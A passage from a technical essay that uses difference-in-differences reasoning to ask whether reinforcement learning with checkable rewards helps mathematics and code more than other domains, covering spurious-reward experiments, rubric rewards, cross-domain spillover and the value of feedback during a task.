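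1. Parallel trends: apart from the check, everything that happened to the model would have raised both scores by the same amount.
2. No spillover: training in $C$ doesn't change performance in $U$. If it adds 20 points to coding and, through skills that carry over, 8 points to legal writing, the estimate is only 12.
3. Comparable scales: a point gained in one domain means as much as a point gained in the other.

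Which domain gained more can depend on the scale. Suppose one domain rises from 50% to 70% and another from 90% to 97%. The first gains more in percentage points, 20 against 7, but the second gains more in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, 1.28 against 0.85. Failures fall by 40% in the first domain and 70% in the second. Someone counting finished jobs would care about percentage points, while someone who needs a long chain of steps to go right would care about failures. The two scales agree on which domain gained more if both domains start at the same level. Otherwise, a difference with the same sign on both scales is safer evidence than one that changes sign.

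### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 is the best-known early comparison. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, and GPT-4o solved 12%. Human raters preferred a preview version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some natural-language tasks. The verifiability explanation predicts this pattern, although the two models may also have differed in their pretraining.

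A second problem with the comparison is that o1 reasons at length before it answers, and reasoning helps some domains more than others even without reinforcement learning. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which covers 14 models on 20 datasets, prompting a model to reason step by step raised its scores substantially in mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Training a model to reason for longer will therefore favor mathematics whatever the reward is, which violates the parallel-trends assumption.

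### One model before and after training

The table gives three pairs of scores, each from successive stages of the same model, which at least holds pretraining fixed. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores before and after a reasoning-focused stage, which followed fine-tuning on a small set of examples. For *Olmo 3* (2025), the pair is the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model before and after its final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The third pair comes from *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), in which Yin, Fu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 competition mathematics problems. The table uses AlpacaEval to represent writing and other open-ended requests. In this test, a language model compares each answer with a reference model's, and the score is the share of comparisons won.

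| Domain | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME) | 59.0 → 74.0 | – | 7.7 → 14.3 |
| Code | 57.5 → 63.5 | 81.9 → 83.5 | 58.5 → 82.9 |
| Science (GPQA) | 66.1 → 70.7 | 57.6 → 58.1 | 43.4 → 43.4 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 78.6 → 74.2 | 4.3 → 29.9 |
| Factual recall | 17.8 → 28.2 | 37.0 → 31.9 | – |

(The code test is LiveCodeBench for the first two models and HumanEval for Qwen. The recall tests are SimpleQA for DeepSeek and PopQA for Olmo.)

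With code as $C$ and open-ended requests as $U$, the estimates are 0.3 points for DeepSeek-R1, 6.0 for Olmo 3 and −1.2 for Qwen. With mathematics as $C$, they are 9.3 for DeepSeek-R1 and −19.0 for Qwen. Only some of these estimates support the idea that RLVR mainly improves checkable work. They seem to disagree mostly because the models differed just before the training.

The Qwen model had never been trained to act as an assistant, so it lost nearly every AlpacaEval comparison at first. Training on mathematics problems was enough to teach it to give usable answers, and its win rate rose sevenfold. DeepSeek's model had already been fine-tuned, but DeepSeek acknowledges that the small fine-tuning set had weakened its reasoning. R1-Zero, a sister model that skipped this fine-tuning, scored 77.9 on AIME and 30.3 on SimpleQA, so the fine-tuned model's gains of 15 points on AIME and 10 on SimpleQA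 may largely be a recovery of ability it had lost.

In Olmo 3, almost three-quarters of the 6-point difference comes from worse performance on open-ended requests, and only 1.6 points from better code. The stage before RLVR had trained the model on preferences between pairs of answers, which raised its AlpacaEval score from 69.1 to 78.6. RLVR then undid part of that gain, and in the later version 3.1 the score was back at 69.1.

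Olmo 3's mid-training stage used no reinforcement learning but produced a much clearer difference between domains. Mid-training follows the main part of pretraining and uses a smaller, curated mix of text, in this case with a lot of extra science and mathematics. It raised the base model's average from 48.4 to 69.7 in mathematics and from 29.8 to 39.7 in code, but only from 76.1 to 79.4 in general question answering. Mathematics gained more than question answering in log-odds as well as in points. Training on more data from a domain can therefore produce the uneven pattern that people usually attribute to checkable rewards.

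### Factual recall as a treated domain

Factual recall is easy to check against an answer key, yet Olmo 3 got worse at it during RLVR. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that RLVR targeting recall directly raised scores on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, from 30% to 46% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23% to 37% for OLMo-2-7B, and from 21% to 34% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama scored 29% after supervised fine-tuning.

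None of the three changed by as much as a point on SimpleQA, where they all scored about 5% or less. Presumably the models had never learned most of those facts, and a reward can't supply them. Recall of facts that a model has learned does seem to have room to improve. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting reasoning models to think step by step raised recall by an average of 0.8%, which suggests that RLVR on mathematics and code had not trained them to recall facts as well as they could.

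For recall, checkability was constant, and the developer's choice of training tasks made the difference. Recall also shows that pretraining data limits the gains from reinforcement learning.

### Time horizons outside software

METR's time horizons can be used to compare progress across domains over years instead of over one training stage. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied the same kind of curve to nine existing benchmarks. Software, science questions and mathematics competitions had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, where an agent operates a screen or web page, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

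A 50-fold gap is $\log_2 50\approx5.6$ doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind software. Software gained far more minutes over any given period, but both domains gained about the same in logarithms, so the difference-in-differences on that scale was close to zero.

AI was much worse at computer use, but nothing in the data suggests that the gap was growing. People often conflate these two claims. Whatever caused the gap either took effect before the period METR studied or delayed progress by a fixed amount of time. A lack of training data could do that, and so could poor tools. METR cites a finding that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of failures on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Difficulty of verification is an unlikely cause, because a program can check whether an agent has changed the right setting or saved the right file. METR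 also points out that running and grading a benchmark usually costs little, which makes it a convenient target for reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore contains hardly any domains that would count as $U$.

The computer-use trend is also uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume how steeply success falls with task length.

The 2025 levels are long out of date. METR still cites the finding of similar trends on its main page, but its software horizons have since grown much faster. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the new rate at about tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold in the original estimate. Its author expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending, which assumes that the rapid growth of this training caused much of the acceleration. Testing that assumption would require new horizon measurements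 for computer use and for work that is hard to check. If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the acceleration, horizons since 2024 should have grown faster for software than for hard-to-check work, and computer use should have kept up with software if developers trained on it.

### Random and wrong rewards

Even a large gain in a domain where answers can be checked might not come from rewarding correct answers. During training, the model also sees more problems, practices the answer format and changes in other ways. A medical trial would control for such effects with a placebo, and the nearest equivalent here is a reward unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

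Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several such rewards in *Spurious Rewards*, using the same algorithm each time. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of competition-style problems.

| The model earned a reward for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Giving its own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Giving a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
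| Nothing (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

If the coin-toss reward is treated as the placebo, checking answers accounts for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points. But the result depends heavily on the model and the test. OLMo models gained noticeably only when correct answers were rewarded, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, whose questions are newer than the model's training data. The other rewards changed the score on that test by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

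A reward assigned by coin toss is as likely to go to a wrong answer as to a right one, so something else must be improving the model. Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to a safeguard in the training algorithm that caps how much each update can raise the probability of a word. A 20% cap lets a word's probability rise from 50% to 60%, but from 1% to only 1.2%. Over many random updates, they argue, this strengthens the model's existing tendencies.

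Qwen wrote out its reasoning as Python code, which it couldn't run, in 65% of answers before training and more than 90% afterwards. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. If those two rates had stayed the same, increasing the share of answers with code from 65% to 90% would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 57.6%. This increase of about 8 points is well short of the 21 points Qwen gained from random rewards, so the more frequent use of code can explain only part of the gain.

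### The replies

Several groups think the result reflects Qwen and the test more than reinforcement learning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the initial scores were too low, and that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports this objection. Qwen's official chat format lowers the untrained model's score, and much of the apparent gain from training only restores the score the model gets without that format.

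Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Both scored zero on a newer set of problems. They then generated new arithmetic problems that the models could not have memorized. Correct rewards produced steady gains on these, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

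The result for wrong answers has a separate flaw. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and found that at least 16% were right. Often the problem had several valid answers, or the checker did not recognize an equivalent form. After they removed these right answers, a model trained on the remaining wrong ones scored 9 points below one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded for boxing its answer. This flaw doesn't affect the coin-toss result, which never used an answer key.

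Other researchers have since found gains from random rewards where memorization is a less likely cause. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report gains in Llama and QwQ models as well, and argue that the cap on updates gives the model no meaningful signal to learn from. They also argue that random rewards harm a strong model less because it produces fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

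The most informative replication uses OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released saved copies from throughout its training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained these copies on synthetic problems. Early in pretraining, even correct rewards hardly helped. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones didn't. Once mid-training had begun, some runs with random rewards also produced large gains.

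To rule out differences in the quality of the attempts, Mao and colleagues trained two copies of the model, one from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. The pretraining copy gained an average of 0.6 or 2.9 points, depending on which copy had written the answers, and the mid-training copy gained 4.5 or 13.7. In the best run, the mid-training copy went from 13.5% to 80%, but the averages are a better guide to what random rewards usually do.

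Why spurious rewards work is an open question, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026). But the experiments agree that correct rewards are far more reliable than random ones on fresh problems, so the check has a real effect. They also agree that the size of the gain depends on what the model learned before, and that part of the gain can appear without any check. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random-reward runs as a routine control, which most of the before-and-after results above lack.

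### A judge instead of a check

Developers can also replace the check with a reward model, which has no answer key and scores a whole response according to what people would probably prefer. Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the same mathematics problems with each method, and it gained 7.2 points on MATH-500 with the reward model and 8.2 with the exact check. A third version, trained only on chat requests with the reward model, gained 7.6 points on MATH-500 and 23.8 on HumanEval, nearly as much as the model trained on checked mathematics. The exact check had a clearer advantage on AIME, where the model trained with it scored 14.3%, compared with 11.7% for the chat-trained model.

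Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model, trained on people's comparisons of answers, may itself recognize sound reasoning. It could then serve as a rough substitute for an exact check. Another possibility is that almost any training brings out abilities Qwen already has. None of their eight main runs used random rewards, so the experiment can't tell these explanations apart. It was also small, at about three hours per run on one machine, and exact checks may matter more once the easy gains are gone.

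On open-ended requests, scores depended heavily on the judge. With the usual judge, the chat-trained model won 61.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and the model trained on checked mathematics won 29.9%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, they won 21.9% and 8.9%. The chat-trained model stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13.

### Rewards from written rubrics

Rubrics are a more explicit way to bring reinforcement learning to work that no program can check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) is an early example of the approach. Someone writes a list of criteria for each task, a language model decides which of them an answer meets, and the reward combines these decisions. A simple version is

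$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A rubric for a memo about ending a lease might give three points for finding the relevant clause, two for the correct notice date and one for plain language. A memo with the right clause, clear prose and the wrong date would earn $4/6\approx0.67$. The same method works for a medical question or a financial report.

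A difference-in-differences analysis can then treat medicine, law and office work as domains that received the treatment late. If the lack of a usable reward was holding them back, their progress should speed up when rubric training begins, and domains still without rubrics should not speed up at the same time.

Coding would be a poor comparison group for estimating the effect of rubrics on medical scores, because developers kept training on coding throughout. Suppose medical scores rise by 15 points after rubrics are introduced, 5 from general improvement and 10 from the rubrics. If coding scores rise by 12 points over the same period, 5 from general improvement and 7 from continued training, the estimated effect of the rubrics is only 3 points. A field without rubrics that rose only by the 5 points of general improvement would give the correct estimate of 10.

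The treatment also combines several changes. A company that wants rubrics for legal work has to pay lawyers to write them, and will probably buy worked examples at the same time, so verifiability, targeting and data all increase together. One way to separate their effects would be to give two copies of a model the same expert-written tasks and examples, but use the rubrics to reward only one copy.

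Outcomes are harder to measure in medicine, science and writing than in code. Gupta and Joshi point out that rubrics and model judges add their own errors in these domains, when the criteria are badly chosen or the judge misapplies them. A model trained on rubrics may learn to satisfy them without doing better work, and its score would still rise on a benchmark that uses similar rubrics. Experts who haven't seen the rubric would need to do the final grading.

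### How developers chose the domains

Developers chose domains for reinforcement learning partly by whether results could be verified. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on such training, advises making tasks verifiable whenever possible, and says most of its own tasks were chosen partly because they were verifiable. DeepSeek could not build a reliable reward for writing, so it relied on human-written examples and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

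The speed of testing also mattered. Software engineering has good automatic tests, but *DeepSeek-R1* explains that they took so long to run that the company did little large-scale reinforcement learning there. As a result, the model was not much better at software engineering than its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3. This fits Wei's law, since speed is one of his five conditions, but developers can overcome slow testing with money and engineering. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a separate stage of reinforcement learning for software engineering, with settings adjusted for its slow, long attempts.

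These choices would have had much the same effect as picking the domains where developers expected the largest gains, though they don't prove that developers did so. Training is more likely to work when the reward is reliable and easy to compute, and when the base model already succeeds some of the time. DeepSeek notes that its base model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, which let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

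Choosing promising domains can bias the estimate for those domains if developers moved into one just as it was about to improve anyway, for example because new pretraining data had arrived. Trends in the treated and untreated domains would then not have been parallel even without reinforcement learning. The larger problem is applying the estimate to other domains. Even a perfect difference-in-differences estimate measures only the effect of reinforcement learning in domains like mathematics and code, where the base model was already strong. A new checker for a field with little public data, such as private contract negotiation, would probably bring a smaller gain at first.

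## Skills that carry over from code and mathematics

Spillover, the effect of training in one domain on performance in another, is hard to rule out for code. Training on code may improve skills that legal reasoning also needs, such as keeping track of conditions and exceptions. If it does, legal scores don't isolate the effect of legal data or of automatic checks on legal work, and law can't serve as an untreated comparison group for coding.

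### Adding up the training from every domain

A simple model treats a domain's improvement as a weighted sum of the training in all domains:

$$\Delta Y_d=\sum_k w_{dk}T_k$$

Here $T_k$ is the amount of training in domain $k$, and $w_{dk}$ is the number of points that one unit of that training adds to the score in domain $d$. The weight $w_{dd}$ is the effect of a domain's own training. The other weights are spillovers, which can be negative.

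Spillover can shrink a difference-in-differences estimate or reverse its sign. Suppose a developer devotes four units of training to code and none to law. Each unit raises the model's score on legal work by 3 points but its coding score by only 2, because coding is already near its ceiling. The coding score rises by 8 points and the legal score by 12, so the estimate is −4, which would wrongly suggest that training on code made the model worse at coding.

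Now suppose the developer adds one unit of legal training, worth 6 points. Legal work gains $12+6=18$ points. Someone who knew only about the legal training would credit it with all 18, three times its real effect.

With 10 domains, researchers have 100 weights to estimate, but each new model supplies only 10 improvements. They therefore need experiments that change the training in one domain at a time.

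### Code in pretraining

The idea that training on code improves other skills comes from research on pretraining. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that up to 50% of a model's training data could be Python without making it worse at natural-language tasks. Adding Python also made models much better at keeping track of changing facts, at least when the rest of their data contained no code.

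An early comparison credited code with better legal reasoning, among other things. But *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) points out that the model with code had trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens compared with about 26.5 billion for a model without code.

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. The table compares three of them with the model trained without code. The changes are relative, so +3.4% means a score 1.034 times as high.

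| Share of code | Reasoning in natural language | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +3.4% | −3.4% |
| 75% | No loss | −31% |
| 100% | −18.3% | −86% |

The timing of code in training also mattered. A model that started with equal amounts of code and text, then continued on text with only 10% code, beat a text-only model by 8.2% on reasoning and 4.1% on world knowledge. Aryabumi and colleagues also tested a final "cooldown" stage, which gives high-quality data more weight. A cooldown with 20% code improved reasoning by 3.6% and world knowledge by 10.1%, while one without code improved only world knowledge, by 3.1%.

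Data quality mattered even more than timing. In models trained entirely on code, replacing a tenth of the data with synthetic, formally verified Python problems raised reasoning scores by 9% and coding scores by 44.9%. Checkability may therefore have helped even before any reinforcement learning, by producing better data, though the synthetic problems probably differed from web code in other ways.

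Petty and colleagues found that training on code can help or hurt performance, depending on the task. They trained models of 374 million parameters, in some cases replacing text with code and in others adding code to a fixed 132 billion tokens of text. In both cases, more code improved performance on arithmetic and on translating sentences into logical formulas. It worsened performance on some tasks that depend on grammar, word meanings or general knowledge. An average over many tasks can hide these opposite effects.

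The effect of code on mathematical skill also depends on what counts as code. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, counted only executable programs, stripped of comments and explanations. They removed this pure code from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, kept pages that mix code with text, and replaced what they had removed with more of the remaining data. In a model of 5 billion parameters, the average programming score fell from 35.4% to 23.1%, but the mathematics score rose from 45.1% to 46.6%. Three other models also improved at mathematics without pure code, by 1.3 to 5 points.

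Zhao and colleagues think earlier studies mostly measured the benefit of text that combines code with explanation. They note that Aryabumi and colleagues counted markup such as HTML as code. Both teams also held the total amount of data fixed, so they measured the effect of replacing one kind of data with another, and code's weight in the formula depends on what it replaces.

The evidence on spillover from mathematics to code is less consistent. Zhao and colleagues report that mathematics data helps with competitive programming but hurts code reasoning. But in their detailed results for four models, all four scored higher on CruxEval, a test of code reasoning, with the mathematics data.

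### Logic before language

Formal logic contains no facts about the world, so any benefit from training on it can't come from extra knowledge. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model of 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of logical derivations that a program generated from 247 rules. Given "P implies Q" and "P", for example, the model learned to write "Q" as the next step. The researchers then discarded the parameters tied to logical symbols, kept the rest, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of web text.

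The model averaged 87.4% on 17 basic language tasks, including word forms and reading comprehension, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on web text. It also needed 36 billion fewer tokens of text to reach 80%. A model that began with sorting and similar procedures scored only 76.8%, so not every formal exercise helps.

Since a program can generate correct derivations without limit, this is an easy way to use a checkable domain to improve performance in others. The gain in general ability may be small, though, because the logic-trained model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was only 0.97% lower. The researchers also kept only tasks on which at least one model with symbolic training had reached 80%, which may favor those models.

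### Training on mathematics alone

How well skills learned after pretraining carry over to other tasks depends on the training method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions, limited to those with correct answers. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

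| Test | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Conversational questions (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Coding scores rose almost 11 points after reinforcement learning without any coding problems, but fell about 8 points after fine-tuning. Using coding as the comparison group would therefore make fine-tuning appear to teach mathematics better. Its estimated effect would be $39.0-(-7.8)=46.8$ points, compared with $42.7-10.9=31.8$ for reinforcement learning, even though reinforcement learning raised the mathematics score more.

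Huan and colleagues saw the same contrast between methods in a survey of more than 20 existing models. They also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations and word choices less, which may be why it did less damage elsewhere. But some of the gains probably have little to do with reasoning, since the original model's score of 10% on conversational questions suggests that it often failed to give an answer in a usable form.

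### Which domains need their own training

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six domains using a collection of problems called Guru. Every problem has an automatic reward, so the domains differ much less than law and coding do in how easily answers can be checked. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then on all 18,000 together.

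Models improved substantially at mathematics, code and science even when they were trained on problems from other domains. They improved much less at logic puzzles, questions about tables, and predicting a program's output or input unless they were trained on those tasks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the base models had seen far more mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out those skills, but they did not measure this exposure. If they are right, a domain with plenty of pretraining data could benefit from checkable rewards in other domains without having a checker of its own.

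The spillover was strongest on easy tests, and harder training problems could reverse it. Compared with training on the full range of mathematics problems, training on a harder selection raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the score on HumanEval, a test of simple coding, from 82.3% to 73.1%. Training on all six domains together matched or beat training on one, but the mixed set had 18,000 problems, while each single-domain set had 3,000.

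Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, provide the closest thing to a full table of weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, separately and in combination. The first row below gives the average scores before training, and the other rows give the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
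|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | +27.2 | −22.6 | +40.7 |
| Mathematics and code | +24.7 | +7.6 | +16.3 |
| Puzzles and code | +9.6 | +7.4 | +46.1 |

Code training raised the puzzle score twice as much as the code score. The estimated effect of code training on coding is 9.8 points when mathematics is the comparison group and −7.0 points when puzzles are.

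All of that gain came from one of the two puzzle tests, Zebra, where the base model's score rose from 0.3% to 31.2%. A version of the same model already trained to follow instructions scored 31.5% on Zebra before code training and only 32.1% after it. The base model therefore probably learned to present its answers properly rather than to solve puzzles. This may also explain why the Guru experiments found so little spillover to logic. There, two mathematics-trained models built on the same base scored 1% or less on Zebra puzzles.

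The weighted sum also fails for some combinations. Mathematics training lowered the code score by 3.2 points and puzzle training raised it by 3.9, so training on both should have left it almost unchanged, but it fell by 22.6 points. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that the order of training also matters and that the effects of one domain on another are often asymmetric. A single weight for each pair of domains therefore can't describe all the effects of training on several domains.

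### When every domain improves together

Spillover can hide a local cause, and general improvement can imitate one, since a new model usually improves in many domains at once, including any that has just gained a checker. A factor model separates general ability from particular strengths:

$$Y_{md}=\mu_d+\lambda_d\,g_m+s_{md}$$

Here $Y_{md}$ is the score of model $m$ in domain $d$, $\mu_d$ is the domain's average, and $g_m$ is the model's general ability. The loading $\lambda_d$ is the number of points that one unit of general ability adds to the score, and $s_{md}$ is the model's strength or weakness in that domain. Difference-in-differences removes general improvement only if the two domains have equal loadings. If a unit of general ability adds 20 points to coding and 12 to legal work, each unit of improvement will add 8 points to the estimate that are unrelated to having a checker.

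Recent analyses find that a general factor explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a share of 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% across 19 models and five benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier study that put the share at 65.6%.

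These figures describe differences between models, not between domains, so the remaining 10% to 35% of the variation is not a limit on how much domain-specific explanations can account for. Factor analysis usually standardizes the scores on each benchmark, which removes $\mu_d$. If every model scored 50 points higher in coding than in law, one factor could account for all the variation between models, but the 50-point gap would still need an explanation.

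The size of the general factor also depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose the standard deviation across models is 20 points for general ability and 5 points for particular strengths. General ability then accounts for $400/425$, or 94%, of the variance. Among only the leading models, the standard deviation of general ability might also be 5 points. If particular strengths varied as much as before, general ability's share would fall to 50%.

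Other results suggest that distinct skills do exist. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, although some of its correlations use as few as five models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analyzes 60 models on 44 benchmarks and finds several underlying skills, and large differences between models that don't show up in overall scores.

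Finding a general factor also does not establish its cause. The factor may partly consist of spillover from code and mathematics, or it may arise because companies with larger budgets train on more of everything.

### Isolating a domain's own training

No domain can serve as an untreated control in leading models. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, emphasized science, mathematics and coding in the mid-training of MAI-Thinking-1 to prepare it for reinforcement learning on reasoning. Any spillover from that material had already affected the model's scores on legal tasks before the reinforcement learning began.

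A developer can still measure what the next round of legal training adds. It could give one copy of a model extra legal training and another copy the same amount of its usual mix, then compare their legal scores. This would not show how much of the model's existing legal ability came from code. That would require training a model without code from the beginning, as Aryabumi, Zhao and their colleagues did at a small scale. Researchers who know only the direction of a spillover can still set a limit on how much code training improves coding. The coding gain minus the legal gain understates that effect if code training also helps legal work, and overstates it if code training harms legal work.

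Spillovers in small open models may be a poor guide to those in frontier models. Most of the reinforcement learning experiments started from Qwen base models that had not yet learned to answer reliably, so almost any training could produce gains elsewhere that a frontier model has already made. In Li and colleagues' experiments, code training lowered the base model's MATH-500 score from 56.4% to 50.8% but raised the instruction-trained version's from 69% to 72%.

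The effect of model size is uncertain too. The Guru experiments showed similar patterns at 7 and 32 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect them in larger models. A larger model might also have room to learn from code without losing other knowledge. But Aryabumi and colleagues found that the trade-off between coding and natural-language tasks got worse as models grew from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The reinforcement learning experiments also relied mostly on short questions with known answers, so they don't directly measure how much training on code helps a model draft a contract.

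## Feedback during a task versus a test at the end

A programmer who makes a mistake often finds out within minutes, while a lawyer drafting a contract may not find out for years. Wei's law is about checking a finished solution, but programming also gives feedback during the work and breaks up into short steps. People often call all three properties "verifiability", although a task can have one without the others.

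### Three properties of programming work

| Property | Example | How it helps training | How it helps a working agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test | A test suite passes or fails the finished program | Supplies the reward | Tells the agent whether to start again, if the agent can run it |
| Feedback during the task | The compiler reports an error on line 40 | Allows partial credit and lets the model practice fixing mistakes | Exposes a mistake before later work depends on it |
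| Short steps | The agent can finish one function at a time | Makes success common enough to learn from | Limits how much the model must consider at once and makes a retry cheap |

Suppose a job has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If nothing reveals the mistakes, the agent succeeds $0.9^{20}\approx12\%$ of the time. Now suppose an error message exposes every mistake immediately and the agent gets one retry. Each step then succeeds with probability $1-0.1^2=0.99$, and the whole job succeeds $0.99^{20}\approx82\%$ of the time, even though the final test is the same.

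An agent that could run only the final test would need up to 13 complete attempts, or 260 steps, to reach 82%. With feedback, the average job takes 22 steps. But if the feedback lets the agent notice only half of its mistakes, its success rate falls to 32%.

Feedback also makes the final test more useful in training. On a job with 100 steps, the agent without feedback would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, so there would almost never be a success to reward. With feedback and one retry per step, the agent would succeed in 37% of attempts.

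### Rewards for steps and partial success

Developers can also build information about intermediate steps into the reward. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), an early example from mathematics, compared a reward model trained on people's ratings of every step in a solution with one trained only on whether final answers were right. The model trained on step ratings was better at picking correct solutions out of many attempts. Paying people to rate steps is expensive, but in programming a computer can produce similar information by running the code.

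One way to use this information is to show it to the model. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF, 2024) among the methods that train a model to correct itself over several attempts. Another way is to give partial credit, most simply by rewarding the model for the share of tests its program passes.

*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of partial credit with a pass-or-fail reward. The researchers trained three small models on 3,521 programming problems, changing only the reward within each pair of runs. The table shows the percentage of test problems the models solved in one attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. GRPO is group relative policy optimization, and RLOO is a similar algorithm.

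| Model and algorithm | Pass-or-fail, 1 attempt | Partial credit, 1 attempt | Pass-or-fail, 16 attempts | Partial credit, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

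With GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first with partial credit than with a pass-or-fail reward, but the advantage faded. By the end, the models trained with the two rewards had the same result on 97% of the training problems, either both solving the problem or both failing it. Giving extra weight to harder tests, or switching from partial credit to pass-or-fail after a third of the training, made little difference.

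Li and colleagues found that programs often pass some tests and fail others, so partial credit differs from pass-or-fail scoring. In groups of attempts with differing scores, 47% of the scores fell between zero and one. But the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. Suppose a problem asks for the shortest route through a map, and nine of its ten tests use tiny maps. A program that tries every possible route passes those nine and runs out of time on the tenth. A program with the right algorithm and a mistake in its last line may fail all ten. Partial credit gives the first program 0.9 and the second zero, even though the first needs a different algorithm and the second needs only a small fix. When no attempt is fully correct, the resulting adjustments to the model tend to point in different directions and cancel out.

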